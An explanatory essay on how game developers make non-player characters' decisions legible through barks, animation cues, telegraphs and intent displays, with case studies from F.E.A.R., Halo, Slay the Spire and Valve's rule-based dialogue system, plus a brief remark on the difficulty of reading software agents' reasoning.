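# Making game characters' decisions readable through barks, animation and telegraphing, and what this suggests for autonomous agents

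## What barks, animation cues and telegraphs are for

A non-player character (here, a "character") is a figure in a video game controlled by the program rather than by a person, such as an enemy soldier, a palace guard or a companion. The program stores each character's goals, knowledge and current choice. Players can't see this internal state directly, so developers use cues to make a character's decisions readable, meaning that an ordinary observer can tell what the character decided and why, or what will come next. A bark is a short line that a character speaks unprompted when something happens, such as "Grenade!" or "I'm hit!". An animation cue is a change of posture, gait or gesture that accompanies a change in internal state. A telegraph is a visible or audible warning that a particular action is about to happen, such as an ogre hauling its club back before the swing. The terms overlap,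 since a soldier who shouts just before throwing a grenade is both barking and telegraphing.

Barks are meant for the player, even when they sound like characters talking to each other. Dill (2013) notes in *What is Game AI?* that the program passes messages between characters in code, and that the spoken line explains the action to the player.

Players need a character's decisions explained because characters can do so little. In *Three States and a Plan*, Orkin (2006) points out that the enemy soldiers in the shooter *F.E.A.R.* only ever move around and play animations. A soldier takes cover by going to a position and playing a duck or lean animation, and attacks by looping a firing animation. So a soldier who ducks behind a crate because somebody shot at him can look exactly like one who ducks there because of a squad order. Unless the developers add something that expresses the reason,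 the player has to guess it.

In *F.E.A.R.*, the reasons for a character's behavior come from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Orkin adapted his version, goal-oriented action planning, from STRIPS, a planner from around 1970. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before it can run) and effects (what will be true afterwards). To kill an enemy, a soldier can fire his gun, which requires a loaded weapon, or strike with his fists or rifle butt, which requires standing close to the target. If the gun is empty, the planner can add a reload before the shot, because reloading has the effect "weapon loaded". Each action also has a numerical weight, and the planner looks for the sequence with the lowest total weight that reaches the goal, using the same search algorithm that finds walking routes through the level. When something blocks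 a step, the planner makes a new plan from the new situation.

None of this search appears on the screen. Orkin describes a soldier who tries to open a door while the player holds it shut, then kicks it, then dives through a window. The player holding the door can follow every step, but one who looked up a few seconds late would see only the soldier passing the door and diving through the window. Orkin also gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier shoots and the assassin leaps down from a wall swinging his fists, but the rat has no attack, so its planner finds no way to satisfy the killing goal and it patrols instead. Nothing in the rat's behavior shows the player that it has the other goal.

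Developers who leave a character's deliberation hidden tend to report that its decisions look random. Dill, who worked on strategy games, warns that a decision can make sense given what the program knows and still look random or wrong to a player who doesn't know it. *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, on the household simulation *The Sims 2*, give the same warning about complicated computation behind the scenes. A hidden state can even make a character look worse than no state at all. *AI, CPU Cycles, and Twitter*, a blog post, gives the hypothetical example of a guard who investigates a noise with his everyday walk, head up and arms at his sides. The code may have him in a highly alert search, but he looks dumber than a guard who ignored the noise. These are impressions from working developers and players, not experimental results, but they agree closely across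 quite different kinds of game.

They disagree about what to do about it. Brown advised against bothering with the computation. Khoo, Dunham and colleagues, working in a university lab, argued similarly in *Efficient, Realistic NPC Control Systems using Behavior-Based Techniques* that elaborate reasoning is overkill for most game characters, because the player may not notice any difference in the behavior. Orkin kept his planner, partly because it saved labor on a team with only one programmer for the characters, but he thought squad behavior was a waste of effort unless the player could see that the coordination was intentional. Either approach can be right for a game, since simple and sophisticated characters may give the player much the same experience if both seem clever.

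### From *Half-Life* to *Skin Deep*

Players expected little from enemies when these techniques took shape. Orkin recalls that players of *Shogo*, a 1998 shooter, were happy if enemies noticed them at all. Valve's *Half-Life*, released the same year, had marines who shouted to each other as they attacked, and players remembered them for years.

In *Thief*, also from 1998, the player is a burglar who hides in the dark, so the whole game depends on judging what a guard has noticed. Paul Neurath, founder of the studio Looking Glass, said in an interview reported by the trade site Game Developer that the stealth system still did not work properly after a year and a half of development. Players got confused signals and could not tell what a guard was thinking or how well hidden they were. Part of the answer was to show them clearly how visible they were.

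By the time of *Halo* (2001), Bungie had made this a design rule. The slides of Butcher and Griesemer's talk *The Illusion of Intelligence* list hidden states among the ideas the team discarded, and name language, posture and gesture as the ways to inform the player. For *Halo 2* (2004), Isla (2005), in *GDC 2005 Proceeding*, called this requirement transparency. It means that an untrained observer must be able to use a character's outward stance to make reasonable guesses about its internal state, and to explain and predict its actions. This standard is demanding because a player might be able to explain an action after the fact ("he ran because I shot his leader") without having had any chance to predict it.

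A character's behavior also has to be exaggerated for players to understand it in the middle of a gunfight. Isla told Game Developer that subtlety "flies straight over the player's head". The small aliens called grunts run away when one of their leaders dies nearby, and he said players noticed this because the fleeing animation was way over the top and came with loud squealing.

*F.E.A.R.* followed in 2005. Dialogue was the last layer on top of its planner, and it let the player know what the soldiers were "thinking". Players liked it, and many told the developers that the soldiers reminded them of the *Half-Life* marines. Orkin took this as a sign of how little had changed in seven years.

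In current games, enemies still respond differently depending on their internal state. In Blendo Games' *Skin Deep* (2025), a game of sneaking around a spaceship, an idle enemy has a large blind spot, so the player can creep up from the side. The blind spot shrinks when the enemy enters the combat state. Blendo Games did this to give players a reason to keep enemies unalerted and to make escape harder once a fight starts. A player who mistakes the combat state for the idle state will try an approach from the side that no longer works.

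### Credit and information

Developers use these cues to make the character seem intelligent and to give the player information to act on. One cue often does both. Isla hopes players will think that the grunt ran away screaming because it was scared of the energy sword, then turned around and fought when it was cornered. A player who thinks this sees the grunt as a living creature, and has also learned that drawing the sword scatters grunts and that cornering one is a bad idea.

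But a cue can make characters seem intelligent without giving the player any information about what they are doing. The *Half-Life* marines are the standard example. According to Khoo and colleagues, each marine acted independently and the program generated yells such as "cover me!" at random, yet players often reported skilled teamwork. A player who heard that line would have learned nothing about where the second marine was, or whether there was one. The example is still a useful illustration, but the claim that the yells were purely random deserves some caution, because Khoo and colleagues call the example anecdotal and their account is not Valve's own.

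The alarm meter in *Dishonored* informs the player without making the guards seem clever. Critpoints' *Stealth Game Spotting Deconstruction* (2015) describes a three-stage alarm above the head of every guard and civilian, which fills as the character comes closer to spotting the player. It displays internal state about as directly as a game can. *Metal Gear Solid* went further and drew the guards' positions and fields of view on a small map, which was so informative that players could get through most of the game by watching it alone. The guards in *Dishonored* also stare towards a player they have half noticed, which can inform the player a little and make the guards seem a little cleverer.

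A display that looks purely informative is sometimes there to keep players believing that a character acts deliberately. People often change their minds, but Dill observes that players tend to suspect a faulty algorithm when a character does. *Creatures*, a game about raising artificial animals, put a "puzzled" icon over a creature that had changed its mind, to show that the change was deliberate.

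The distinction matters because a cue gives the player useful information only if it depends on the internal state it appears to report. A random or false cue can still earn credit, like the *F.E.A.R.* soldier's call for reinforcements that nobody sends, but only if the player doesn't find out. Dill makes the more general point that cheating in games works while the player doesn't know about it, but that discovering it changes the whole experience, usually for the worse.

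### The Tale-Spin effect and the Eliza effect

In *Expressive Processing* (2009), digital media scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin describes two ways a program's surface can mislead people about what is happening underneath. One is the already well-known Eliza effect, and the other is its opposite, which he named the Tale-Spin effect.

The Tale-Spin effect occurs when an elaborate process looks simple because its workings are hidden. Tale-Spin was a story generator that James Meehan built in the 1970s. Its characters had goals, made plans, and speculated about the plans of others, sometimes several levels deep, but hardly any of this appeared in the stories. In the draft section *EP 5.4* (2008), Wardrip-Fruin quotes a story in which Tom asks Wilma whether she would tell him where some berries are if he gave her a worm. The next sentence is "Wilma was inclined to lie to Tom." The program may have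 considered at length what Tom would do and what Wilma stood to gain, but to a reader, as Wardrip-Fruin says, the decision might as well have been random. Yet the program printed in detail which hall and which valley Tom walked through.

Readers could not discover how Tale-Spin worked by playing with it either, because it only let them choose from restricted menus. *Three Play Effects*, a conference abstract on the same ideas, names several well-known critics who judged the program by its output and failed to see what made it interesting. Wardrip-Fruin thought this would be hard to fix, because the program would have to store the inferences it made while planning and then summarize them in a way that somebody would want to read.

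In the Eliza effect, by contrast, simple processes look elaborate. Eliza, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, played a therapist largely by turning a user's typed remarks into questions. The draft section *EP 1.6* (2008) attributes the illusion to the audience's expectations, which supply a complexity that the program lacks. In *EP 2.3* (2008), Wardrip-Fruin recalls that the illusion fell apart quickly when he played with Eliza as a teenager. If a user types that the program is about to repeat the remark as a question, it does so.

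Restricting the interaction can help preserve the illusion. Wardrip-Fruin cites an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students put questions to a supposed counselor and received only yes or no, chosen at random. The students continued to believe that someone was considering their problems. Wardrip-Fruin thinks that if the answers had been even slightly more varied, inappropriate ones would soon have broken the illusion. Short enemy lives may have a similar effect in shooters, because players have little time to notice a soldier's mistakes. Orkin's slides give an estimated lifespan of 12.23 seconds for enemies in *F.E.A.R.*

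*F.E.A.R.* shows both effects. In *EP 6.2* (2008), Wardrip-Fruin treats the game's squad dialogue as a remedy for the Tale-Spin effect, and reports that as a player he could correctly tell from the soldiers' lines when they had lost track of him. Players also saw the soldiers flank them, but Orkin says the game had no flanking behavior. A soldier heading for the only safe cover he knew of might have to go around a wall, and would then come out at the player's side. Commenting on the draft, Orkin described the chatter as an effect layered on top of a central squad controller, not as individuals truly communicating. It would have been hard for players to tell from the screen which of their inferences to trust.

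People who work with software agents face the same difficulty. A software agent here means a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Someone supervising an agent can read what it writes and see its tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, but cannot see the process that produced them. The agent may explain its reasoning, but that explanation is another output and may not report what led to the action. A supervisor can therefore miss the planning behind a bare list of commands, or read a fluent paragraph and infer planning that never took place. A game can benefit when players make the second mistake, but a supervisor deciding whether to let the next command run needs to avoid both.

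## Choosing which decisions to reveal and which to hide

A character makes far more decisions than a player could follow. By Isla's account, the enemies in *Halo 2* had around 50 behaviors to choose from, and the program had to run 30 times a second. Voicing and animating every choice would make the few that matter hard to notice. So before anyone records a line, a designer has to list the character's decisions and work out whether the player needs to know about each one, when, and what they could do with the knowledge. A player who makes a noise needs to know that a guard has decided to investigate before he arrives, but doesn't need to know which wall he has chosen to lean on.

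Some decisions matter so little to the player that the program needn't make them carefully. *The Sims 2* had a complicated rule for which urinal a character would use. If there were three in a row and somebody was at the leftmost, he should take the rightmost, unless he had an odd personality. The rule didn't work reliably. According to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*, the developers replaced it with a random number generator, and players were just as happy to make up stories about the result. But Brown conceded that in a sandbox game it hardly matters what happens, as long as it's interesting. A guard's decisions matter more to a player who is hiding from him.

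### Halo's rules

Bungie made it easier to choose what to reveal by giving its enemies less to hide. In their 2002 talk on *Halo*, Butcher and Griesemer listed randomness, hidden states and a "fuzzy" emotion system among the ideas the team had discarded. The team used plain cause and effect instead, with enemies responding to events such as discovering an opponent, hearing gunfire, taking damage or seeing a death. Players can usually see the cause because they are usually the ones shooting.

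Bungie then gave each decision its own animation and dialogue. Ideally these showed what the enemy had decided, but where that was impossible, Bungie still wanted the player to know that it had decided something. That's a useful fallback, since a player who knows something has changed will at least look again.

*Super Mario World* (1990) has an even simpler case of one visible cause with one visible effect, which Rueben, Horrocks and Martinez (2022) use as an example in their study of how games show what a character can see. Its ghosts attack only when the player's back is turned, opening their mouths and floating closer. A player can work out the whole rule by turning around a few times.

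*Halo* has too many behaviors for players to learn them all this way, so Bungie also gave each enemy species one dominant trait. Grunts are cowards that hide when somebody aims at them and panic when one of their leaders, the armored Elites, dies. Elites are aggressive. They rarely hide, and they charge when they take massive damage. These traits are only tendencies, since in the slides hurt Elites also seek cover.

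A trait like this helps players predict behavior they haven't seen yet. A player who has watched grunts run after an Elite dies, and concluded that they are cowards, can guess that a grunt will also run the first time the player charges at it. The guess will usually be right if the designers derived the new behavior from the same trait. The trait also helps players interpret movements they only glimpse. A grunt sprinting sideways is probably escaping, while an Elite doing the same is probably looking for a better shot.

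This depends on players learning the right trait early, so Bungie made the first Elite terrifying and the first Grunt an easy kill. It also gave the species consistent roles, so players could expect an unprepared enemy when they saw only Grunts and a serious fight when they saw Elites.

*Halo 3* was less strict about both randomness and traits. Bungie engineer Max Dyckhoff says in the interview *Saved Films/AI Behavior* that very few choices used a random number, because players should get a typical reaction to a given action. The exceptions were mostly big changes of state. For example, a Brute who loses his armor may randomly go berserk and charge, but only if the player is neither very far away nor very close and not too many others are already berserk. The player can't know whether he will charge, but once he does, he behaves dependably and strikes anyone who comes within a certain distance.

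Grunts in *Halo 3* can also respond to their leader's death with a suicidal charge instead of running away. A player who has learned that grunts are cowards won't expect this. Bungie limited how many could charge at once, which Dyckhoff remembered as one on normal difficulty and three on the hardest. The limit seems sensible because players can still rely on grunts being cowardly most of the time.

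### When complexity looks like randomness

Isla wanted characters to be transparent, meaning that an untrained observer should be able to read them from the outside, and he listed transparency among the things that complexity puts at risk. More behaviors can make a character seem more sensible, because it responds properly to more situations. But they can also give the player what Isla called a murky experience, in which characters seem to act "randomly" rather than "intentionally".

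The grunts' retreat in *Halo 2* shows how this can happen. When a leader dies and no other leader is nearby, the program adds fleeing to the grunts' options for a second or two, though a higher-priority behavior can still override it. Suppose a player kills an Elite leader in each of two rooms. The grunts run in one room but stay in the other, because a second Elite is behind a pillar. Both decisions are sensible, but they look random to a player who hasn't seen the second Elite.

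Every condition that affects a decision is one more thing the player has to notice. A designer can remove the condition or make it visible, for example by having the second Elite shout at the grunts to hold. The worst option is to leave it hidden in the code and hope that players sense the extra intelligence.

Isla also wanted to avoid "dithering", or switching rapidly back and forth between two or more actions, at all costs. A soldier's program might score taking cover at 0.51 and attacking at 0.50, then reverse those scores a thirtieth of a second later. If the scores kept switching, he would start to crouch, start to stand, and start to crouch again. Each choice would have a reason, but none would last long enough for the player to recognize it. Announcing each decision would make this worse, because the soldier would shout contradictory things several times a second.

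A common remedy is to give the current action a bonus. If taking cover gets an extra 0.10 once it has begun, attacking has to beat it by a clear margin before the soldier switches. *Halo 2* mostly avoided scores because Isla found that adjusting them was almost impossible with 20 or more competing behaviors. Instead, each behavior had a yes-or-no test for whether it could run, and the program usually chose the first one on an ordered list that passed. Isla chose this method so that developers could control priorities precisely, but such rules are also easier for a player to put into words. For example, one rule amounts to "keep fighting, but if the player gets into a vehicle, get in too".

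### Alert states, next moves and beliefs

Once designers decide that players need to know about a decision, they still have to choose how much to disclose. Stealth games often disclose only a guard's alert state, a rough category such as idle, suspicious, searching or fighting. Guards in *Thief* and thugs in *Batman: Arkham City* announce this state by muttering when they hear something, calling out when they spot the player, and grumbling when they give up. A player hiding behind a wall can hear these lines without seeing the guard. The lines don't reveal exactly where the guard will look or how close he came to noticing the player.

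Other stealth games show the alert state with meters or movement. *The Sensory Systems of Guards in the Game*, an article on *Thief*, mentions the rising detection meter in *Far Cry* and the guards in *Splinter Cell*, who pretend they didn't really see the player and walk over for a closer look. Most games leave out smell. A game can usually show that a guard has seen or heard the player, but it's hard to show that he has smelled them.

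Designers disagree about how finely to divide these states. The developer of *Monaco*, a game about burglary, wanted feedback to be a plain yes or no wherever possible. Critpoints reports that he thought beginners can't act with much certainty in a graded system until they get a feel for it. *Mark of the Ninja* is similarly strict. According to We Make Stuff For Fun's *Understanding the Player Experience, Part 3*, a player is visible when standing in light or in a guard's cone of vision. This suits a game about a master of stealth, because the player always knows whether they are visible.

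Some turn-based games go further and display an enemy's exact next move. *Why revealing all is the secret of Slay The Spire's success* (Wiltshire, 2018) describes how the card game's two developers arrived at this design. In their first prototypes, players had no idea what enemies would do, so they had to guess whether to play an attack card or a defense card. This was a serious problem in a game where losing one fight can end an hour's progress. The developers then added a line of text at the top of the screen describing the enemy's next action. This worked for one enemy, but with several, players had to click on each to read its plan, and playtesters kept playing cards on the wrong one.

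The developers then put an icon above each enemy. Icons couldn't convey as much nuance as text, but players could read them at a glance. At first the icons showed only a rough range of damage, because the developers feared that exact numbers would turn the game into arithmetic. A small sword meant up to 5 points of damage, a bigger sword 5 to 10, and so on up to a scythe for 25 or more. This made players think harder, since they wondered whether the damage was random and whether they should be calculating odds. When the developers showed exact numbers to their most experienced testers, performance didn't change, because those players had already memorized nearly all of them. With the numbers displayed, new players no longer had to memorize them.

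Nobody who tested the exact numbers wanted to go back. Players no longer had to defend every turn just in case, so they could attack harder or use a safe turn to play a card that would help later. This account is a small team's recollection of informal tests, and one developer admits they had too few testers. But the design has lasted, and Untapped.gg's *How to Read Enemy Intent in Slay the Spire 2* describes the same kind of display in the sequel.

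*Into the Breach*, a tactics game about defending cities from giant bugs, displays every enemy's attack. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Into The Breach* describes the order of play, in which the monsters commit to their plans, the player acts, and then the attacks happen. The player can change what an attack hits, for example by shoving a bug aside so that its attack lands on empty ground. The display can be exact because the program has already chosen the attack before the player moves.

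The developers of *Into the Breach* in effect chose which behaviors to keep partly by whether they could display them. Wiltshire, in *Into the Breach's interface was a nightmare to make*, reports that they spent half of the game's four years of development on the interface. More flexible targeting covered the board in marks that only the developers could read, because they already knew what every enemy did, so they limited attacks to three kinds: hitting the next tile, firing along a line until something gets in the way, and lobbing a shot over obstacles. They also cut attacks that hit star- or triangle-shaped areas, and a boulder-throwing weapon that they enjoyed but couldn't explain.

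*Third Eye Crime* displays where the guards believe the player is. The player controls Rothko, a telepathic art thief. Once a guard has spotted him, red areas mark where the guards think he is hiding, according to Blast Magazine, which interviewed Isla about the game. Isla said the game was ultimately about tricking the guards into doing the wrong thing. It focuses on the chase after a guard has seen the thief, whereas most stealth games focus on the approach.

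The red areas come from an occupancy map. The program divides the level into small cells and gives each one a probability that the thief is there. While a guard can see him, his cell has all the probability. When the guard loses sight of him, the probability spreads to nearby cells, because the thief could have moved. When a guard checks a cell and finds it empty, its probability drops to zero and the others rise so that the total stays at 100 percent. For example, if the thief is equally likely to be in any of four alcoves, each starts at 25 percent, and when the guard finds one empty, the other three rise to about 33 percent. Isla (2013) remarks in *Third Eye Crime* that an algorithm like this rarely becomes the core mechanic of a commercial game.

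Displaying a belief is especially useful when the belief is wrong. Characters in *Halo 2* could hold false beliefs because each one kept its own record of where it had last perceived its targets. In Prima Games' *An interview with Damian Isla of Bungie*, Isla counts enemies who can make mistakes among the series' foundational ideas. But a guard who charges into an empty alcove can easily look broken. If the player can see that the guard believed the thief was there, the player can tell that he was fooled.

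### The case for hiding

In the comments under Wiltshire's article on *Slay the Spire*, a reader who designs for a collectible card game objected that showing the enemy's next move removes the skills of anticipation, prediction and bluff. Another replied that the pleasure of those skills comes from playing a human, and that against a program only calculation really works. That's a good reply for *Slay the Spire*, where each monster has only a few moves and no hand of cards to bluff with, but it would be weaker for a game that simulates a scheming rival.

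A better reason to hide information is to create tension. We Make Stuff For Fun quote Tom Leonard, *Thief*'s lead programmer, as wanting to hold players "on the cusp". A player crouching in half-darkness while a guard stares in their direction is tense because they don't know what he has seen. A detection meter reading 40 percent would remove that uncertainty.

*Alien: Isolation*, a horror game in which one monster hunts the player through a space station, keeps even more hidden. Gamasutra's *The Perfect Organism* explains that the program tracks how much menace the player has faced. When the level has peaked for too long, the alien retreats into the air vents and then heads for vents ahead of where it expects the player to go. Displaying the menace level would help players survive, but they would watch the number and wait for it to peak when they are supposed to be afraid of the alien.

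Designers who favor disclosure reply that hiding information often tests the wrong skill. Anthony Giovannetti, one of the *Slay the Spire* developers, came to see the lack of exact numbers as an "artificial memory barrier", since good players learned them anyway. His colleague Casey Yano had at first preferred playing without the numbers, because he could get into a flow of blocking and attacking without much thought. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Once more Into the Breach*, another developer argues that giving players all the information lets designers put them in trickier situations.

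*Slay the Spire* lets players choose an item that gives them more energy to play cards each turn but hides what enemies are about to do. One commenter on Wiltshire's article said this made the game nearly impossible, while another said good players know the enemies' patterns and can manage without the display.

The reply is convincing for games in which players have time to think and lose a lot by guessing wrong. It is much less convincing for *Alien: Isolation*, which people play for the uncertainty. Even there, the designer has to choose carefully what to hide. Hiding where the alien will appear frightens players, but if they can't tell whether it noticed a loud noise, they could just think the game is broken.

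### One guard, six decisions

In a hypothetical first-person stealth game, the player is a burglar who spends much of the time behind walls or inside cupboards. A guard can "announce" a decision by saying something, "show" it through his movement alone, or "hide" it, in which case the game gives no deliberate cue when he decides.

| The guard's decision | When the player needs to know | What the player can do with it | Treatment and reason |
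|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate a noise | Before he leaves his post | Move away, or slip past the empty post | Announce, because the player may not be able to see him |
| Choose where to search next | As he sets off | Circle around to a place he has already checked | Show, by turning his head and then walking there; a line at every stop would get tiresome |
| Attack | Before the first blow | Run, hide or fight | Announce, because he may come from behind |
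| Give up the search | As soon as he does | Leave the hiding place | Announce, because from inside a cupboard a guard who has given up sounds like one who is standing still |
| Wait in ambush by the exit | Only as the player gets close | Find another way out | Hide, because an early warning would ruin the surprise |
| Pick a place to rest on patrol | Never | Nothing | Hide, because no plan depends on it |

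How to treat each decision depends on what the player can see. In a game viewed from above, like *Third Eye Crime*, the player could watch the guard walk back to his post, so the guard wouldn't need to say he had given up.

The ambush is the hardest decision to settle. Leaving the guard's usual post empty would give an attentive player a fair chance to suspect something, and would help everyone else understand afterwards why they were caught. But if getting caught wiped out an hour of progress, the designer would do better to show the ambush in advance, perhaps with the guard's shadow across the doorway, and make the ambush harder to get around.

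## Writing and triggering spoken lines

Once a designer decides that a guard should announce he is investigating a noise, somebody has to write the lines, and the program has to choose when to play them. Suppose the player knocks over a bottle near two guards. The program registers an event, "heard a noise", and looks up the lines that go with it, perhaps "What was that?", "Did you hear something?" and "Just rats." Then it discards the lines that don't fit. "Did you hear something?" needs a second guard nearby, and "Just rats" would mislead the player if the guard is about to come and look. The program picks one of the remaining lines, often at random, for a guard to speak, and the other guard may answer.

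Any of these steps can end in silence. Nobody may have written a line for the event, none of the lines may fit, or another character may already be shouting about something more urgent. In a busy fight, most events have to go without a line because there are far more of them than anyone could listen to. The Unreal Engine documentation for the shooter *Gears of War 2* describes characters whose set of lines for each kind of event can be empty.

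### How the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* came to talk

Craig Hubbard, the designer of *F.E.A.R.*, says in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Dark Signal* that the team made enemy soldiers announce what they were doing and reacting to because players weren't noticing it. Somebody then suggested that soldiers should also refer to the player's location. Hubbard loved the idea, but the technical side terrified him. His fear is understandable, because before a soldier can shout that the player is behind the crates, somebody has to label the crates, and the player has to stay there long enough for the line to be true.

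Orkin, in *Combat Dialogue in FEAR*, later summarized this as a rule: "If the AI didn't say it, it didn't happen." He adds that developers mostly remember the game for its planner, but that reviews and forum posts show the coordinated squads stood out to players.

The squad lines come from a layer of the program above the individual soldiers. As Orkin describes it, a coordinator regularly groups nearby soldiers into squads. Each squad carries out at most one joint behavior at a time, such as getting everyone to cover while one member keeps firing. Because this layer has information about all the soldiers, it can look for a dialogue sequence that fits what the whole squad is doing. When a soldier runs to a crate, for example, the squad layer has information that his own code lacks, which is that somebody else is firing to protect him. A player is likely to miss this too.

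Orkin's team turned announcements into conversations wherever possible. When a soldier gets shot, a squad mate asks for his status, and he replies that he's hit or that he's all right. When the squad is searching, one soldier asks another whether he sees anything, and the other says no or calls out a known or suspected position. The player learns more from this exchange than from one soldier asking "Where did he go?", because it reveals that there are two soldiers and whether the second has also lost the trail.

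Some lines explain why a soldier does nothing. A soldier who stays put while the player shoots at him looks stupid, even if the program is trying to move him and can't find a better position. So he shouts "I've got nowhere to go!" This would be hard to show with animation alone.

Programmers attached all these lines by hand at various places in the code, and Orkin says it took a lot of trial and error to get soldiers to say the right things at the right times. In one case, an explosion had severed a soldier's limbs, and his ally still asked him, "What's your status?" This mistake is easy to make because a programmer looking at the code for injuries sees a natural place for the question and has no particular reason to think about limbs.

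Orkin's remedy was to let the planner choose lines the same way it chooses actions. He was exploring this at MIT, and it is not in *F.E.A.R.* Each line would have preconditions for saying it and effects the speaker expects. If a grenade landed near an ally, a soldier would shout a warning because he expects the ally to get away. A soldier who wants a door open could open it himself or order a squad mate to do it. The planner would compare the two options, taking into account who is closer to the door and who has the higher rank, since soldiers don't usually shout orders at a superior.

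This would probably have prevented the question to the dismembered soldier. The question is meant to find out how he is, and a planner doesn't choose an action whose effect is already true. But Orkin's examples are about effects on other soldiers, while barks are meant for the player. To produce lines for the player, developers would have to give the planner a goal such as "the player knows that we are moving up" and a way to estimate what the player already knows, which is the hard part.

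### *Halo*'s filters and its 5,147 lines

Butcher and Griesemer's slides on *Halo* describe hundreds of decisions and events per second that enemies and marines could speak about, such as getting hurt, seeing an enemy, throwing a grenade or seeking cover. The program filtered these by priority, context, uniqueness and relevance. Butcher and Griesemer don't define the filters, but priority would probably put a grenade warning ahead of a boast, context would block a line that doesn't suit the situation, uniqueness would stop two marines saying the same thing, and relevance would drop remarks about something that hardly matters. The program then picked a type of dialogue at random, and characters nearby could reply. All of this was "for flavor only", which presumably means that no character acted on what another one said.

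The slides list 57 events, 166 types of dialogue, 12 speaking characters and 5,147 recorded lines. If every character had lines of every type, there would be 1,992 combinations (166 × 12), with an average of about 2.6 lines each. That's very few for a long game. If a character has three lines of one type and the game picks among them at random, he has a one in three chance of repeating his previous line of that type, and a player who hears four is certain to hear a repeat.

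The average is misleading, though, because Bungie didn't spread the lines evenly. According to *Producing Audio for Halo* (O'Donnell, 2002), each character had 15 to 20 lines for damaging an enemy, which happens constantly. Many rarer types must therefore have had only one or two lines, which may be fine if a player hears those types only twice in the whole game. There were also nearly three types of dialogue for each event, so the same event could trigger different kinds of remark.

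Even with 15 lines, if the program picks at random every time, the first five picks have a 53 percent chance of including a repeat. With 20 lines, the chance passes one half at the sixth pick. A marine in a long firefight could easily speak that many lines within a few minutes, and O'Donnell thought a single player might spend 20 to 70 hours on the game.

### Valve's rules

Hooking lines into the code by hand also limits what writers can write about. In a 2012 talk, Elan Ruskin of Valve described the usual arrangement, in which a programmer guesses which events a character might comment on and gives the writer a spreadsheet to fill in. If the writer thinks of another situation that deserves a line, she has to ask the programmer for a new hook. That takes time, so fewer lines get written.

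Valve built a system that lets writers decide for themselves when a line should play. It developed the system over several games and took it furthest in the zombie shooter *Left 4 Dead*. Four survivors fight through levels that people replay many times, with enemies and supplies in different places each time, and any of the four may be dead by the second half. Valve couldn't set a remark about a monster to play at a warehouse door, because the monster might not be there. The survivors also had to pass on useful information. A human teammate who spots ammunition in a dark corner can tell the others, and Valve wanted the program-controlled survivors who fill in for missing players to do the same.

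In this system, a fact is one piece of information about the game, such as "health is 57" or "the map is the swamp". When something happens that a character might talk about, the program gathers facts into a query. It first adds the event, then facts about the character, such as his health, his weapon and which friends are nearby, and then the contents of his memory and the state of the world. A criterion is a test of a single fact, such as "health is between 30 and 60". A rule is a list of criteria with a response attached, usually a recorded line, and it matches only if every criterion is true.

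The important decision was to put all the facts into every query, whether or not they seemed relevant. This let writers make any line depend on anything the game tracked. Fixing the case of the dismembered soldier would then take one extra criterion on the rule for "What's your status?", provided the program recorded his missing limbs as a fact.

Several rules often match the same query. A survivor who sees a zombie on a merry-go-round has also seen a zombie, so both the specific line and the general one are available. Valve tried to pick the most specific rule and found that scoring each rule by its number of criteria worked best. If two rules tie for the highest score, the program chooses between them at random.

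Suppose a soldier is under fire. The query contains these facts: the speaker is a soldier, the event is "under fire", he knows of 0 free cover positions, he has 2 living allies, and his health is 80. A writer has given him three rules.

| Criteria | Line | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker is a soldier; event is "under fire" | "Taking fire!" | 2 | Matches |
| Speaker is a soldier; event is "under fire"; free cover is 0; living allies are 1 or more | "I've got nowhere to go! Cover me!" | 4 | Matches and wins |
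| Speaker is a soldier; event is "under fire"; free cover is 0; living allies are 0; health is below 30 | "I'm done for!" | 5 | Fails, because two allies are alive |

The soldier asks for cover. The rule with five criteria is the most specific of the three, but a single false criterion disqualifies it. Suppose the player kills both allies while the soldier's health is still 80. The rule with four criteria fails because he has no allies, and the one with five fails because he is too healthy, so he shouts "Taking fire!" and stays where he is. The player again sees a soldier who seems too stupid to move. Without changing the other rules, the writer can add a fourth that requires only the speaker, the event and the lack of cover, with the line "I've got nowhere to go!"

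Counting criteria is a crude way to measure importance. A joke that requires rain, a tin roof and three healthy friends would be chosen over the plea for cover if a writer attached it to the same event. Ruskin mentions that criteria could be weighted differently, but he found that a plain count worked best. Writers can also predict its results easily, which matters when one team has to manage more than 10,000 lines, as Valve did for the *Left 4 Dead* series.

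### Memory and replies

A rule can also write facts back into a character's memory, and later queries will include them. In one of Ruskin's examples, a robot sees a barrel for the first time, makes a remark, and records that it has seen one. The next barrel matches a different rule, so the robot makes a different remark. Facts can also expire, as when Nick, a gambler in *Left 4 Dead 2*, opens a conversation and the rule marks him as speaking for the next few seconds.

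Replies work the same way. Nick's line ends by sending an event to Rochelle, another survivor, and the program searches her rules for a reply. Her reply, if she has one, may send an event back to Nick, and the conversation continues until nobody has a matching rule. A line can also send its event to everyone within earshot, and the character with the best match replies. Coach, an older survivor, has specific lines for encouraging an injured friend, so he usually replies if he's nearby. If he isn't, someone else may have a more general line, and if nobody does, the injured survivor complains to himself.

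The program looks for the reply only when the first line has finished, because the situation may have changed by then. Suppose Coach is talking about his favorite rock band and a zombie attacks Ellis. Ellis's reply requires that he isn't in danger, so its rule no longer matches and the conversation stops. The programmers didn't have to write special code for interruptions. Naughty Dog wrote longer exchanges for the enemies in *The Last of Us* (2013) as chains. Game Engine Architecture's *Conversations* describes a version in which each segment is one line by one speaker, and an ID links it to the next.

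Emily Short, an interactive fiction writer who saw Ruskin's talk, pointed out that Valve's characters speak only to react, not to achieve goals. They still give a strong illusion of being aware of their situation. This approach is much less ambitious than Orkin's plan, but Valve shipped several games with it.

### Making the search fast

A naive search would be very slow, because for each criterion in every rule, the program would scan the whole query for the fact being tested. With 10,000 rules, eight criteria per rule and 300 facts, that could mean 24 million comparisons for a single remark.

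Valve got its biggest speedup from grouping the rules beforehand by speaker, event and map, so that the program searches only the relevant group. When Nick is reloading, for example, it skips Rochelle's lines and any lines about being hit. A group of about 50 rules with eight criteria each requires at most 400 tests, and Ruskin says the whole search takes less than a microsecond.

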